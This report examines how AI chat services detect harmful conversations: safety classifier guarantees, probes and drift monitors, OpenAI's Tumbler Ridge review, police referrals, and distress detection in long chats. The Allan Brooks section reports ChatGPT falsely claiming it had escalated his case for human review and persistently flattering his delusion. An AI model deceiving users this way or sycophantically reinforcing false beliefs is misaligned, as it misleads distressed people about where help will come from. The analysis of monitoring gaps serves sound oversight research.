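| Step-by-step maths solutions, where a wrong answer counts as unsafe | A model trained to grade each step | Over 90% for Mistral 7B, at a false alarm limit of about 30% |
| Conversations in which testers tried to get harmful replies from a model | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | Below 80% |
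| Single exchanges with labels for harmful words | A small model trained on similar exchanges | Close to 100% |

False alarms stayed within the limits in all three. On average, the method flagged wrong maths solutions about halfway through. A more complicated method, which learns how scores normally develop at each step, caught more of the wrong solutions, but much later. When the researchers replaced the grading model with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra computation, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

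The guarantee limits how often safe conversations set off an alarm, but most alarms can still be false. The experiments used false alarm limits of 5% and higher. In a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms, so at most 0.2% of alarms would be true. The method allows a much stricter limit, but the paper doesn't show how many harmful conversations it would then catch.

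Longer conversations can also break the guarantee, because each turn is another chance for the score to fall below the threshold. If each safe turn has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 5% in a ten-turn conversation and 22% in a fifty-turn one. If an operator calibrated on short conversations, long ones would produce far more false alarms than it expected.

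### Correcting individual verdicts

A classifier can also apply the wrong policy consistently. An operator that downloads a classifier gets the developers' idea of harm, which may differ from the operator's. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) correct the classifier's verdicts without retraining it.

The method adds two small probes that read the classifier's activations and estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, where an error lets harm through, and the other handles "unsafe" verdicts, where an error blocks something harmless. If the estimated probability exceeds 50%, the method reverses the verdict. Using separate probes instead of one shared probe improved agreement with the policy in all 60 comparisons.

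The probes learn from examples labelled under the operator's policy. In these experiments, GPT-5-Nano read the policy and labelled the examples. Its labels matched the human labels on 92% of one dataset and 93% of the other. Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on both datasets, which contain single exchanges in English. The arrows show the change after correction.

| Classifier and collection | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano | Missed unsafe items recovered | Harmless items blocked | Agreement with human labels |
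|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
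| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

The method can teach a classifier a new rule. An assistant violated the operator's policy by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contained nothing harmful yet. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had never learned this rule. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their recall was initially about 12 points lower for this rule than for familiar ones, and the correction reduced the gap to less than 2 points.

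Agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose in all six cases, but that was what the probes had learned to predict. Agreement with people fell in two of the six, including a 3-point drop for WildGuard on WildGuardMix. The probes pull every classifier towards GPT-5-Nano's judgement, so a classifier that already agrees with people more often than GPT-5-Nano does will agree with them less. The WildGuard result is a little unfair to the method, because WildGuard had trained on some of the test items.

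The rarity of harm in live traffic is a bigger problem for these results. Beaver's 13-point gain on PKU-SafeRLHF came from a collection with many unsafe items. If the error rates stayed the same on live traffic with one dangerous chat in 10,000, agreement would depend almost entirely on the harmless chats, and the correction would lower it from about 98% to 91%. In a million chats, the correction would block about 70,000 more harmless ones and catch fewer than 100 more dangerous ones. An operator would avoid much of this by training the probes on its own traffic, where they would learn that a "safe" verdict is nearly always right, but they would then have very few missed dangerous chats to learn from.

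### Watching for drift without labels

The same probes can help an operator notice when its classifier starts to fail. If they estimate error probabilities of 1%, 2%, 2% and 15% for four "safe" verdicts, the expected error rate for the group is their average, 5%, and nobody has to label the items. By contrast, a count of blocked items wouldn't reveal a new kind of harm that the classifier lets through.

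Sandoval and Topcu use a monitor that counts how often the estimated probability that a verdict is correct falls below 95%, and how often it falls below 50%. It compares these counts with those for normal traffic and raises an alarm when the excess builds up. To test it, they left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then added them one at a time to a stream of ordinary items for Llama Guard 3. The new category's share rose gradually from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category had reached a median of 11.5% of the traffic. About 420 items from the new category would have arrived by then.

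It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. A service with a million chats a day would complete a run of that length in under half an hour, so it would need a much stricter setting. A simpler monitor, which only checks whether the classifier's scores have shifted, also detected all 100 changes, slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms in the same 90 runs. Many operators who only need to detect drift would reasonably prefer the simpler monitor.

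Neither monitor has been shown to detect a change in very rare harm. If dangerous chats became ten times as common, rising from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, their share of traffic would still be only about a hundredth of the share at which these alarms went off. The experiment is more relevant to a large change, such as a new group of users making a new kind of request.

After an alarm, the operator labels recent items and retrains the probes. Retraining with up to four batches of 300 labels, plus 300 to check the result, met the required standard in 79 of 100 cases. The median number of labels used was 600. In the other 21 cases, the operator would have had to retrain the classifier itself. But the standard allowed recall to be up to 5 points below its level before the drift, and recall rose in only 44 of the 79 successes. In many of the other 35 successes, the old probes were probably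 good enough already.

Repeated repairs caused another problem because the monitor treated the new mixture of traffic as normal after each one. In two of five longer simulations, it raised no alarm when another category arrived. Without an alarm there were no new labels, so the operator would have had no way to tell whether the latest change was harmless.

The averages equal the true error rate only while the probes' probabilities are accurate, and drift toward a new kind of traffic can make those probabilities inaccurate. A rise in the average is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but a steady average is weaker evidence that nothing has changed.

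### Who labels the rare cases

Both methods rely on trustworthy labels, which are hard to get because serious harm is rare. Under Schirmer and colleagues' formula, a false alarm limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 safe conversations, even if the threshold flags none of them. An operator can collect these fairly easily, since almost any random conversation is safe.

Limiting misses is much harder. A 10% limit on misses requires at least nine dangerous conversations, and with only nine, the threshold would have to catch them all. If one chat in 10,000 is dangerous, people would need to read about 90,000 random chats to find nine. An operator could instead use conversations written by testers, as one of the experiments did, but the guarantee would then cover only harm that looks like the testers' attempts.

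Human reviewers also raise false alarms. Suppose they wrongly mark one harmless chat in 1,000 as dangerous. After 90,000 chats, they would have about 90 wrong "dangerous" labels alongside the nine right ones, and a threshold set to catch 90% of the chats with that label would mostly catch harmless ones. Additional reviewers should check every chat marked as dangerous, which is practical because there are only about 100. Finding the dangerous chats that the first reviewer marked as safe would mean rereading the other 89,900.

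Language models can read that many chats, but their labels have the same weakness. GPT-5-Nano disagreed with people on 7% to 8% of items in the two collections. Sandoval and Topcu suggest a panel of several judge models. A panel would reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but the operator would still need human labels to find mistakes all the models share.

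## The Tumbler Ridge account and how ChatGPT chats are reviewed for violence

A safety filter can correctly flag a dangerous user without preventing harm, because people have to decide how to respond. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed and banned the account, and considered telling the police but decided not to. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner shot dead eight people in British Columbia, six of them at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then killed herself, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

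OpenAI gave its explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, two days after a meeting with him and other ministers. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" for contacting the police. OpenAI discovered the killer's second account only after her name became public, and it then shared the account with the police. The letter doesn't include the date she opened the second account or what she wrote there.

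### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. The process may have been somewhat different in June 2025, but the letter describes enough of the same steps to show the step at which this case stopped.

| Step | What OpenAI described in April 2026 | The account in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Software looks for signs of harm in users' messages and behaviour | The software flagged it |
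| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged activity in context | Staff reviewed it |
| Ban or dismissal | Staff ban the user, dismiss the case or pass it on for closer review | OpenAI banned it |
| Deeper investigation | Staff assess the risk using structured criteria, with experts' help in difficult cases | The letter doesn't mention this step |
| Referral | OpenAI tells the police about an imminent and credible risk to others | Staff considered a referral and decided against it |

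The software includes classifiers and reasoning models like those in the previous section, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. Most flags are likely to be false alarms, so reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behavior over time. Signs that users may harm themselves can lead to other responses, including alerts to parents.

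OpenAI says that it tells no one but the user about most bans for violence. In those cases, the user learns that OpenAI has noticed something, but their family, school and local police do not. After a ban, OpenAI also can no longer monitor the person unless it finds their next account. OpenAI tries to detect banned users who come back, but its system missed the second Tumbler Ridge account.

The software picked out the right account from hundreds of millions, and reviewers took it seriously enough to ban it. OpenAI then decided not to alert the police, and a better classifier would not have changed that decision.

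### A lower bar for telling the police

Before the shooting, OpenAI's rule already allowed referrals to the police. According to an earlier statement reported by Gizmodo, reviewers could refer someone if they judged that the person posed an imminent threat to others. In the Tumbler Ridge case, reviewers looked for imminent planning and didn't find it.

Under the revised rule, a case can meet the standard of "imminent and credible risk" even if the user never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack. Suppose someone writes for weeks about hating former classmates and admiring past killers, but never names a weapon or a date. A reviewer might have found no plan to report under the old rule, but the same messages could now justify a referral because of what they suggest about the person.

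O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. That may well be true, but it is easy to conclude now that the user has killed eight people. A fairer test would mix those chats with similar ones from people who never hurt anyone, and ask reviewers who didn't know the outcomes which accounts they would refer. Neither the letter nor the April post reports such a test.

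The word "imminent" is also a problem. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so on a strict reading the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. The new rule keeps the word. If it would catch this account, OpenAI must now be reading "imminent" quite loosely, and reviewers need to know how loosely. (The second account might have contained later and clearer warnings, but OpenAI would have had to find it first.)

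OpenAI had begun revising the rule before the shooting, since its letter says it brought in mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago". The letter doesn't mention reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rule, and the phrase "if it were discovered today" suggests that it applied the new rule only to new cases. An operator that lowers its threshold for referral should look again at recent cases that fell just short of the old threshold. These cases are far fewer than new flags, and a reviewer has already judged each of them serious.

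In the letter, O'Leary also committed OpenAI to setting up direct contacts with Canadian police, getting better at finding banned users who return, and periodically reassessing the thresholds in its automated detection.

### The records that outsiders haven't seen

Without seeing the chats, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers misapplied a reasonable rule or followed a bad one. If they misapplied it, they need better training or a second opinion on hard cases. If the rule was bad, OpenAI was right to change it. The letter supports the second explanation, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI wrote it.

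British Columbia's government tried to get the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, and it sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the attorney general's complaint that the company would not hand them over. Victims, relatives and witnesses are also suing. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Premier David Eby blamed 30 of these lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation. In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. McIntyre reports that the company argued that conversations with AI deserve the same US constitutional protection as books and video games.

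The province's privacy commissioner, who is independent of the government, is also investigating. The commissioner's office ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A company can have legitimate reasons to contest such an order, including other people's privacy. But an independent office could examine the reviewers' decision without publishing anyone's chats, so this investigation is a better way than most to find out what went wrong.

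### How much the reviewers can read

A referral rule is useful only if someone reads the flagged chat in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of people responsible for millions of messages who "cannot keep up". OpenAI's April post doesn't give the number of reviewers, the number of flags or the usual wait for review.

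ChatGPT handled roughly 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025. If the software flagged one in a million and each flag took ten minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 70 reviewers on duty every day, each reading for six hours. If it flagged one in 100,000, OpenAI would need more than 700.

A small shortage of reviewers soon causes long delays. With 60 reviewers instead of 71, the backlog would grow by about 410 flags a day. After a month, a new flag would wait nearly six days if reviewers took cases in the order they arrived, which is far too long for an imminent threat.

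Reviewers can start with the cases that the software ranks as most serious. But an account with no stated target or date, the kind the revised rule is meant to catch, could easily rank low. To get the full benefit of the rule, OpenAI would have to change the ranking or hire more reviewers, as well as change the reviewers' instructions.

### How early to report

People who want earlier reporting can argue that the police would have had months to investigate between the ban and the attack. The ban itself gave the police no information, and OpenAI knew only what the user had typed. The police can find out whether there are guns in the house, talk to relatives and check for earlier complaints, so a report that looks weak to OpenAI may matter a great deal to them.

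Critics have two separate worries, and a higher bar for referring users to police would help with only the second. The first is surveillance, because software scans people's chats and staff read some of them even if OpenAI never calls the police. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that people also read ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the chats contain sensitive personal information. Meeting this objection would take limits on who can open a chat and why. OpenAI says that its safety reviewers have limited access to user information and must keep it confidential.

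The second worry is that OpenAI will refer harmless users to the police. People write violent fiction, vent about their bosses and confess frightening thoughts they would never act on. A visit from armed police to someone in a mental health crisis can go badly wrong and, unlike a ban, can't be reversed on appeal. If people learn that such chats may reach the police, some may also stop talking about violent thoughts or switch to an unmonitored model on their own computer. ChatGPT would then have no chance to calm them down, and OpenAI wouldn't see any threats it might need to report.

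Much of the disagreement comes down to a few numbers that nobody knows well. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user will attack if nobody acts, and *e* the chance that the police would prevent the attack after a referral. If an attack does harm *H* and a wrongful referral does harm *C*, a referral does more good than harm on average when

*peH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose an attack is as bad as 1,000 wrongful referrals and the police would prevent half the attacks they hear about. OpenAI should then refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 500 chance of attacking. The threshold rises to about 1 in 50 if the police would prevent only 5% of those attacks, or if they would still prevent half but an attack is only as bad as 100 wrongful referrals.

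Even someone who thinks a killing is vastly worse than a mistaken police visit should therefore care how well the police handle these reports. With a reporting threshold of 1 in 500, a user at the threshold is almost certainly harmless, and it would be reckless to treat them as a suspect in a murder plot. A lower threshold is much easier to defend if the police first make a discreet check. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised in Canada could help if the people who receive the reports investigate before sending officers.

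PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but doesn't require it to do so. In the letter, O'Leary presents the new referral rule as OpenAI's own commitment and cites no legal duty to report. A company can loosen or tighten this kind of rule without outside approval.

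### The Florida arrest

Before an arrest in Florida in September 2026, Anthropic followed a similar sequence that ended in a referral. According to the arrest report described in *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), a woman told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's monitoring picked up the statements and that a human review team reported them.

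Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Court records show a felony charge dated 30 September, four days after the first message, under a state law on threats of mass shootings and terrorism. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the charge as a second-degree felony.

The arrest and the charge are confirmed, but the account of how Anthropic found the chat comes from the police. Constantin reported in early October that Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case. The public record also doesn't establish that the woman intended to attack anyone. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary". If so, she may not have expected any person to read the threat, and a court may have to decide how much that matters. But people can write real plans in a diary, so the remark doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to report her.

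The case is weak evidence about the harder question in Tumbler Ridge. If the arrest report is accurate, the woman named a target and mentioned a weapon, so even a fairly strict referral rule might have covered her messages. The case does show that reviewers can act within days when a threat is this explicit.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. This is broader than OpenAI's stated rule because it covers property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. But the policy permits sharing without requiring it, and Anthropic's reviewers may well use a stricter test in practice.

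### What 200 referrals can show

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, or a little more than two a day. If people sent messages at the same rate as in July 2025, that is about one referral for every 1.2 billion messages.

The announcement gives almost no other detail. It doesn't name the countries involved or state how many cases led to arrests or charges, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It also gives no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the revised rule has led to more referrals.

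OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

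Those dates put his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began, and it can't be one of the 200. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the complaint is fair, because a reader who sees only half of the conversation can't tell whether someone is planning a crime or writing a story with a chatbot's help.

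The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes an August case in which OpenAI reported a man to the FBI for allegedly writing detailed plans to murder his ex-girlfriend. The entry concludes that the report "plausibly prevented harm". The qualifier "plausibly" is appropriate because nobody can know what the man would have done if he had not been arrested.

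The same difficulty affects the total. Suppose 200 people each had a 1 in 500 chance of attacking in a given quarter, and referrals let the police prevent half of the attacks. The referrals would then prevent one attack every 15 months, on average. The chance of a quarter without an attack by any of the 200 would be about 82% with the referrals and 67% without them. Such a quarter would therefore be very weak evidence that the referrals had worked, even if the policy was worth having.

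OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already lists government requests for user data, with 620 for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Referrals are OpenAI's own decision, but a similar table of them by country and type of threat should be feasible.

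The most useful addition would be whether the police confirmed a plan, found a person who needed medical help, or decided that there was no danger. These findings would not prove what would have happened if the police had not been told, but a high share of cases with no sign of danger would be a reason to raise the threshold for telling them.

Comparisons of referrals over time will need care because OpenAI is also changing the product. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A fall in referrals could then mean that fewer people are dangerous, or that ChatGPT is ending some conversations before the user writes anything that would justify a report.

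Even complete police findings would cover only the people OpenAI reported. To learn about the others, the company could search for the attacker's accounts after every publicly reported attack, much as it found the second Tumbler Ridge account once it had a name. It could then publish how many attackers had used ChatGPT, how many it had flagged beforehand and how many it had referred to police. The search would miss people who used false names, and the numbers would be small, but outsiders could use them to make their first estimate of how often the process misses someone who later kills.

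## Detecting distress and self-harm in long ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI also looks for users who may harm themselves or who are losing touch with reality. These users are often harder to find than someone who threatens a named target, because the danger can build up over weeks of messages that each look harmless.

A classifier that checks each message separately can miss signs of distress that emerge only across a conversation. Over a fortnight, for example, someone might ask ChatGPT how to find a new home for a dog, how to close a bank account and how to apologise to a sister after years of silence. No single request warrants a flag, but a person who read all three might well worry, especially if the user had also written about feeling like a burden. In a statement quoted in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test*, OpenAI acknowledged that conversations can "start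 out benign or exploratory" and later turn to sensitive subjects.

### Scoring a message, a conversation or an account

| What the detector reads | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | An explicit statement, immediately | Anything that depends on earlier messages | Many false alarms from heavy users |
| The conversation so far | A darkening mood, or replies that keep reinforcing a false belief | Signs spread over separate chats | The cost of rereading long text |
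| An account over weeks | A rising number of worrying messages | A crisis on a new account | A lasting record of someone's mental health |

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a simple detector for whole conversations. A general-purpose language model checks the dialogue so far for signs that the user and the chatbot are behaving as if they had a personal relationship. It runs this check five times, and the operator decides how many of the five results must agree.

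Suppose one reading catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations. If the readings' errors were independent, requiring three of the five to agree would catch 94% of true cases and wrongly flag 0.9% of harmless conversations. Requiring all five would almost eliminate false alarms but catch only 33% of true cases. Real gains will be smaller, because five readings by the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers tried the detector on 30 dialogues written by Claude, and it sometimes raised a flag at the user's first message. Real conversations are probably less clear-cut than these dialogues.

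Rereading takes more computation as a conversation grows. If each of 200 turns has 100 words, a detector that reads every turn once processes 20,000 words, while one that rereads the whole conversation after each turn processes about 2 million. Rereading after every 20 turns would take a more manageable 110,000 words, but the detector might then flag a crisis up to 20 turns late.

### Allan Brooks's million words

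*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) describes how Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, became delusional over 21 days in May 2025 with ChatGPT's encouragement. He believed he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Even spread over a full month, that is ten hours a day, and an operator could detect this warning sign without reading the messages.

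Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and published the results that October in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He used classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released earlier that year. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness. These shares come from 200 messages, according to All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions*. If Adler chose the messages at random, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

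The analysis shows what the tools could detect, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI was running in May 2025. Adler ran the classifiers himself, months later, and Landymore notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it used them. So Adler's remark to Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" doesn't show that OpenAI had the scores and ignored them. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

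A high share of flags also doesn't prove that the classifiers would make a good alarm. ChatGPT flattered many users that spring, so the classifiers might flag many ordinary replies too. Still, even a mediocre classifier can become useful over a long conversation. Suppose it flags 85% of replies in a delusional conversation and 30% of replies elsewhere. A single flag is weak evidence, but an alarm that requires at least 14 flags in 20 replies would catch 98% of delusional conversations and go off in only about one in 4,000 ordinary ones. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is too optimistic because a user who wants praise for a poem may get 20 flattering replies in a row. An operator would have to measure the false alarm rate on real conversations.

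These classifiers have the advantage of scoring the chatbot's replies. Detecting a delusion from the user's messages requires guessing whether a claim about a mathematical breakthrough is a symptom, a joke or part of a novel. The chatbot's constant agreement is a fault in all three cases, and the operator can correct it without diagnosing anyone.

Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. When he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, it replied that it was escalating the conversation and later that the case was "marked for human review". Neither was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't request a human review or see whether automatic flags exist. Such an assurance is dangerous because a distressed user may stop looking for help elsewhere.

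Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which at first explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked for the case to go to the safety or legal staff, he got a general message about hallucination that encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote again with files of excerpts, but OpenAI still didn't engage with the details. Detailed complaints had helped Anthropic find faults in Claude, but apparently nobody at OpenAI recognised what Brooks had sent. Sending any support message that mentions psychological harm to trained staff would be an easy improvement.

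Outsiders can test for this kind of spiral, though so far only in conversations a tiny fraction as long as Brooks's. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each and compared ChatGPT-style apps with the API that software developers use. The comparison matters because testers nearly always use the API, but the people at risk use the apps.

### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

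Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of discussing self-harm with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October they amended the complaint to allege intentional misconduct instead of recklessness, according to *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the parents' side.

The family's *First Amended Complaint*, by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, with a confidence score above 50% for 181 of them and above 90% for 23. According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family also alleges that the last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite the content of the earlier messages, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations.

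If these figures are right, a filter that acted only on scores above 90% would have missed 94% of the flagged messages. The case for scoring the whole account is much stronger, but the result depends on what is measured. The family also alleges that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. If each chat was one message, about 1% of his messages were flagged in both periods. A monitor that tracked the share of messages flagged could have shown no change while the number of flags grew roughly eightfold.

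The complaint presents the scores as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected in real time. It also attributes the photograph's score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can run on any text or image. So the scores don't by themselves prove that anyone at OpenAI, or any live filter, had them while Adam was alive. OpenAI's internal records could show whether they did.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

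These points bear on what caused the death, and a court will have to weigh them, but they are a weak answer to the complaint about monitoring. If ChatGPT urged one teenager more than 100 times to seek help, its replies contained more than 100 signs that he was in danger, and counting them would have flagged the account.

The Raines filed in San Francisco Superior Court, where 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI were under way in December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families there still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

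### Estimating how many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common such conversations are. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used that figure to convert the first two percentages into numbers of people. The last column multiplies OpenAI's percentages of messages by the 2.6 billion messages users were sending each day in July 2025.

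| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 1.3 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 260,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 780,000 |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. ChatGPT has since passed 1 billion weekly users. If the shares haven't changed, the first two rows would now represent 1.5 million and 700,000 people. But OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improve.

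The figures show that a very rare kind of conversation can involve more people than any company could interview, let alone treat. Distress is common everywhere, so none of this shows that ChatGPT causes it.

A random sample of 10,000 users would contain only about seven with signs of psychosis or mania, and chance could easily make that three or fourteen. An operator can get a more reliable estimate by first sorting users with a classifier and then having clinicians check some from each group.

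Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 users out of a million. Clinicians review 500 of them and confirm 60%, which implies about 1,200 true cases among the flagged users. They also review 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged users and find no cases, but that is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.06%, or another 600 cases. The true prevalence could be anywhere from 0.12% to 0.18%, before allowing for error in the estimate for flagged users. Most of the uncertainty comes from cases the classifier may have missed.

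False alarms are an even bigger problem when the operator wants to act on individual cases. A classifier that is wrong about 1% of unaffected users would flag 8 million people a week by mistake, while 1.2 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error for the 0.15% figure.

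Accuracy is a particularly misleading measure here. According to OpenAI documentation cited in the Raines' complaint, the company's moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But if 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of all messages.

Even a low error rate per message can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a typical user sends 25 messages a week. It would wrongly flag about 0.25% of users every week, or 2 million people. Someone who sends 300 messages a day would have a 19% chance of a false alarm each week. An operator that reacted to every flag would therefore mostly pick out its heaviest users. Twenty flags in a week would be hard to explain by chance, because even someone who sends 300 messages a day would average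 only about 0.2 false flags. This is the best argument for counting each account's flags and comparing the total with the number expected by chance.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65%, both in conversations about suicide and self-harm and in those about psychosis and mania. It gave no starting rate for live traffic, so the number of unsatisfactory replies that remain is unknown. If 1% of replies to the 1.3 million daily messages with signs of suicidal thinking were still unsatisfactory, that would be 13,000 a day.

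An automated grader scored the new model at 91% and the previous GPT-5 at 77% on a deliberately difficult set of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm. On similar conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The improvement is probably real, since it appeared in both evaluations, but the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers, which limits how precisely anyone can measure it.

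OpenAI says its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. That is encouraging, but very long use requires higher reliability. If each reply has a 99.9% chance of being safe, someone who gets 300 replies in a day has a 26% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

Adler has pointed out that companies are more inclined to publish figures that make them look good, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. Even small independent tests are therefore valuable.

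### Alerts that parents didn't receive

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and added alerts about eating disorders. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, tested the product and published the results in October in the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* from its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute takes some funding from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates.

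Its testers sent ChatGPT a set of prompts in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, testing more than 4,000 prompts in total. This before-and-after design is a good way to find out what the launch changed, although OpenAI may have changed other things in the same weeks.

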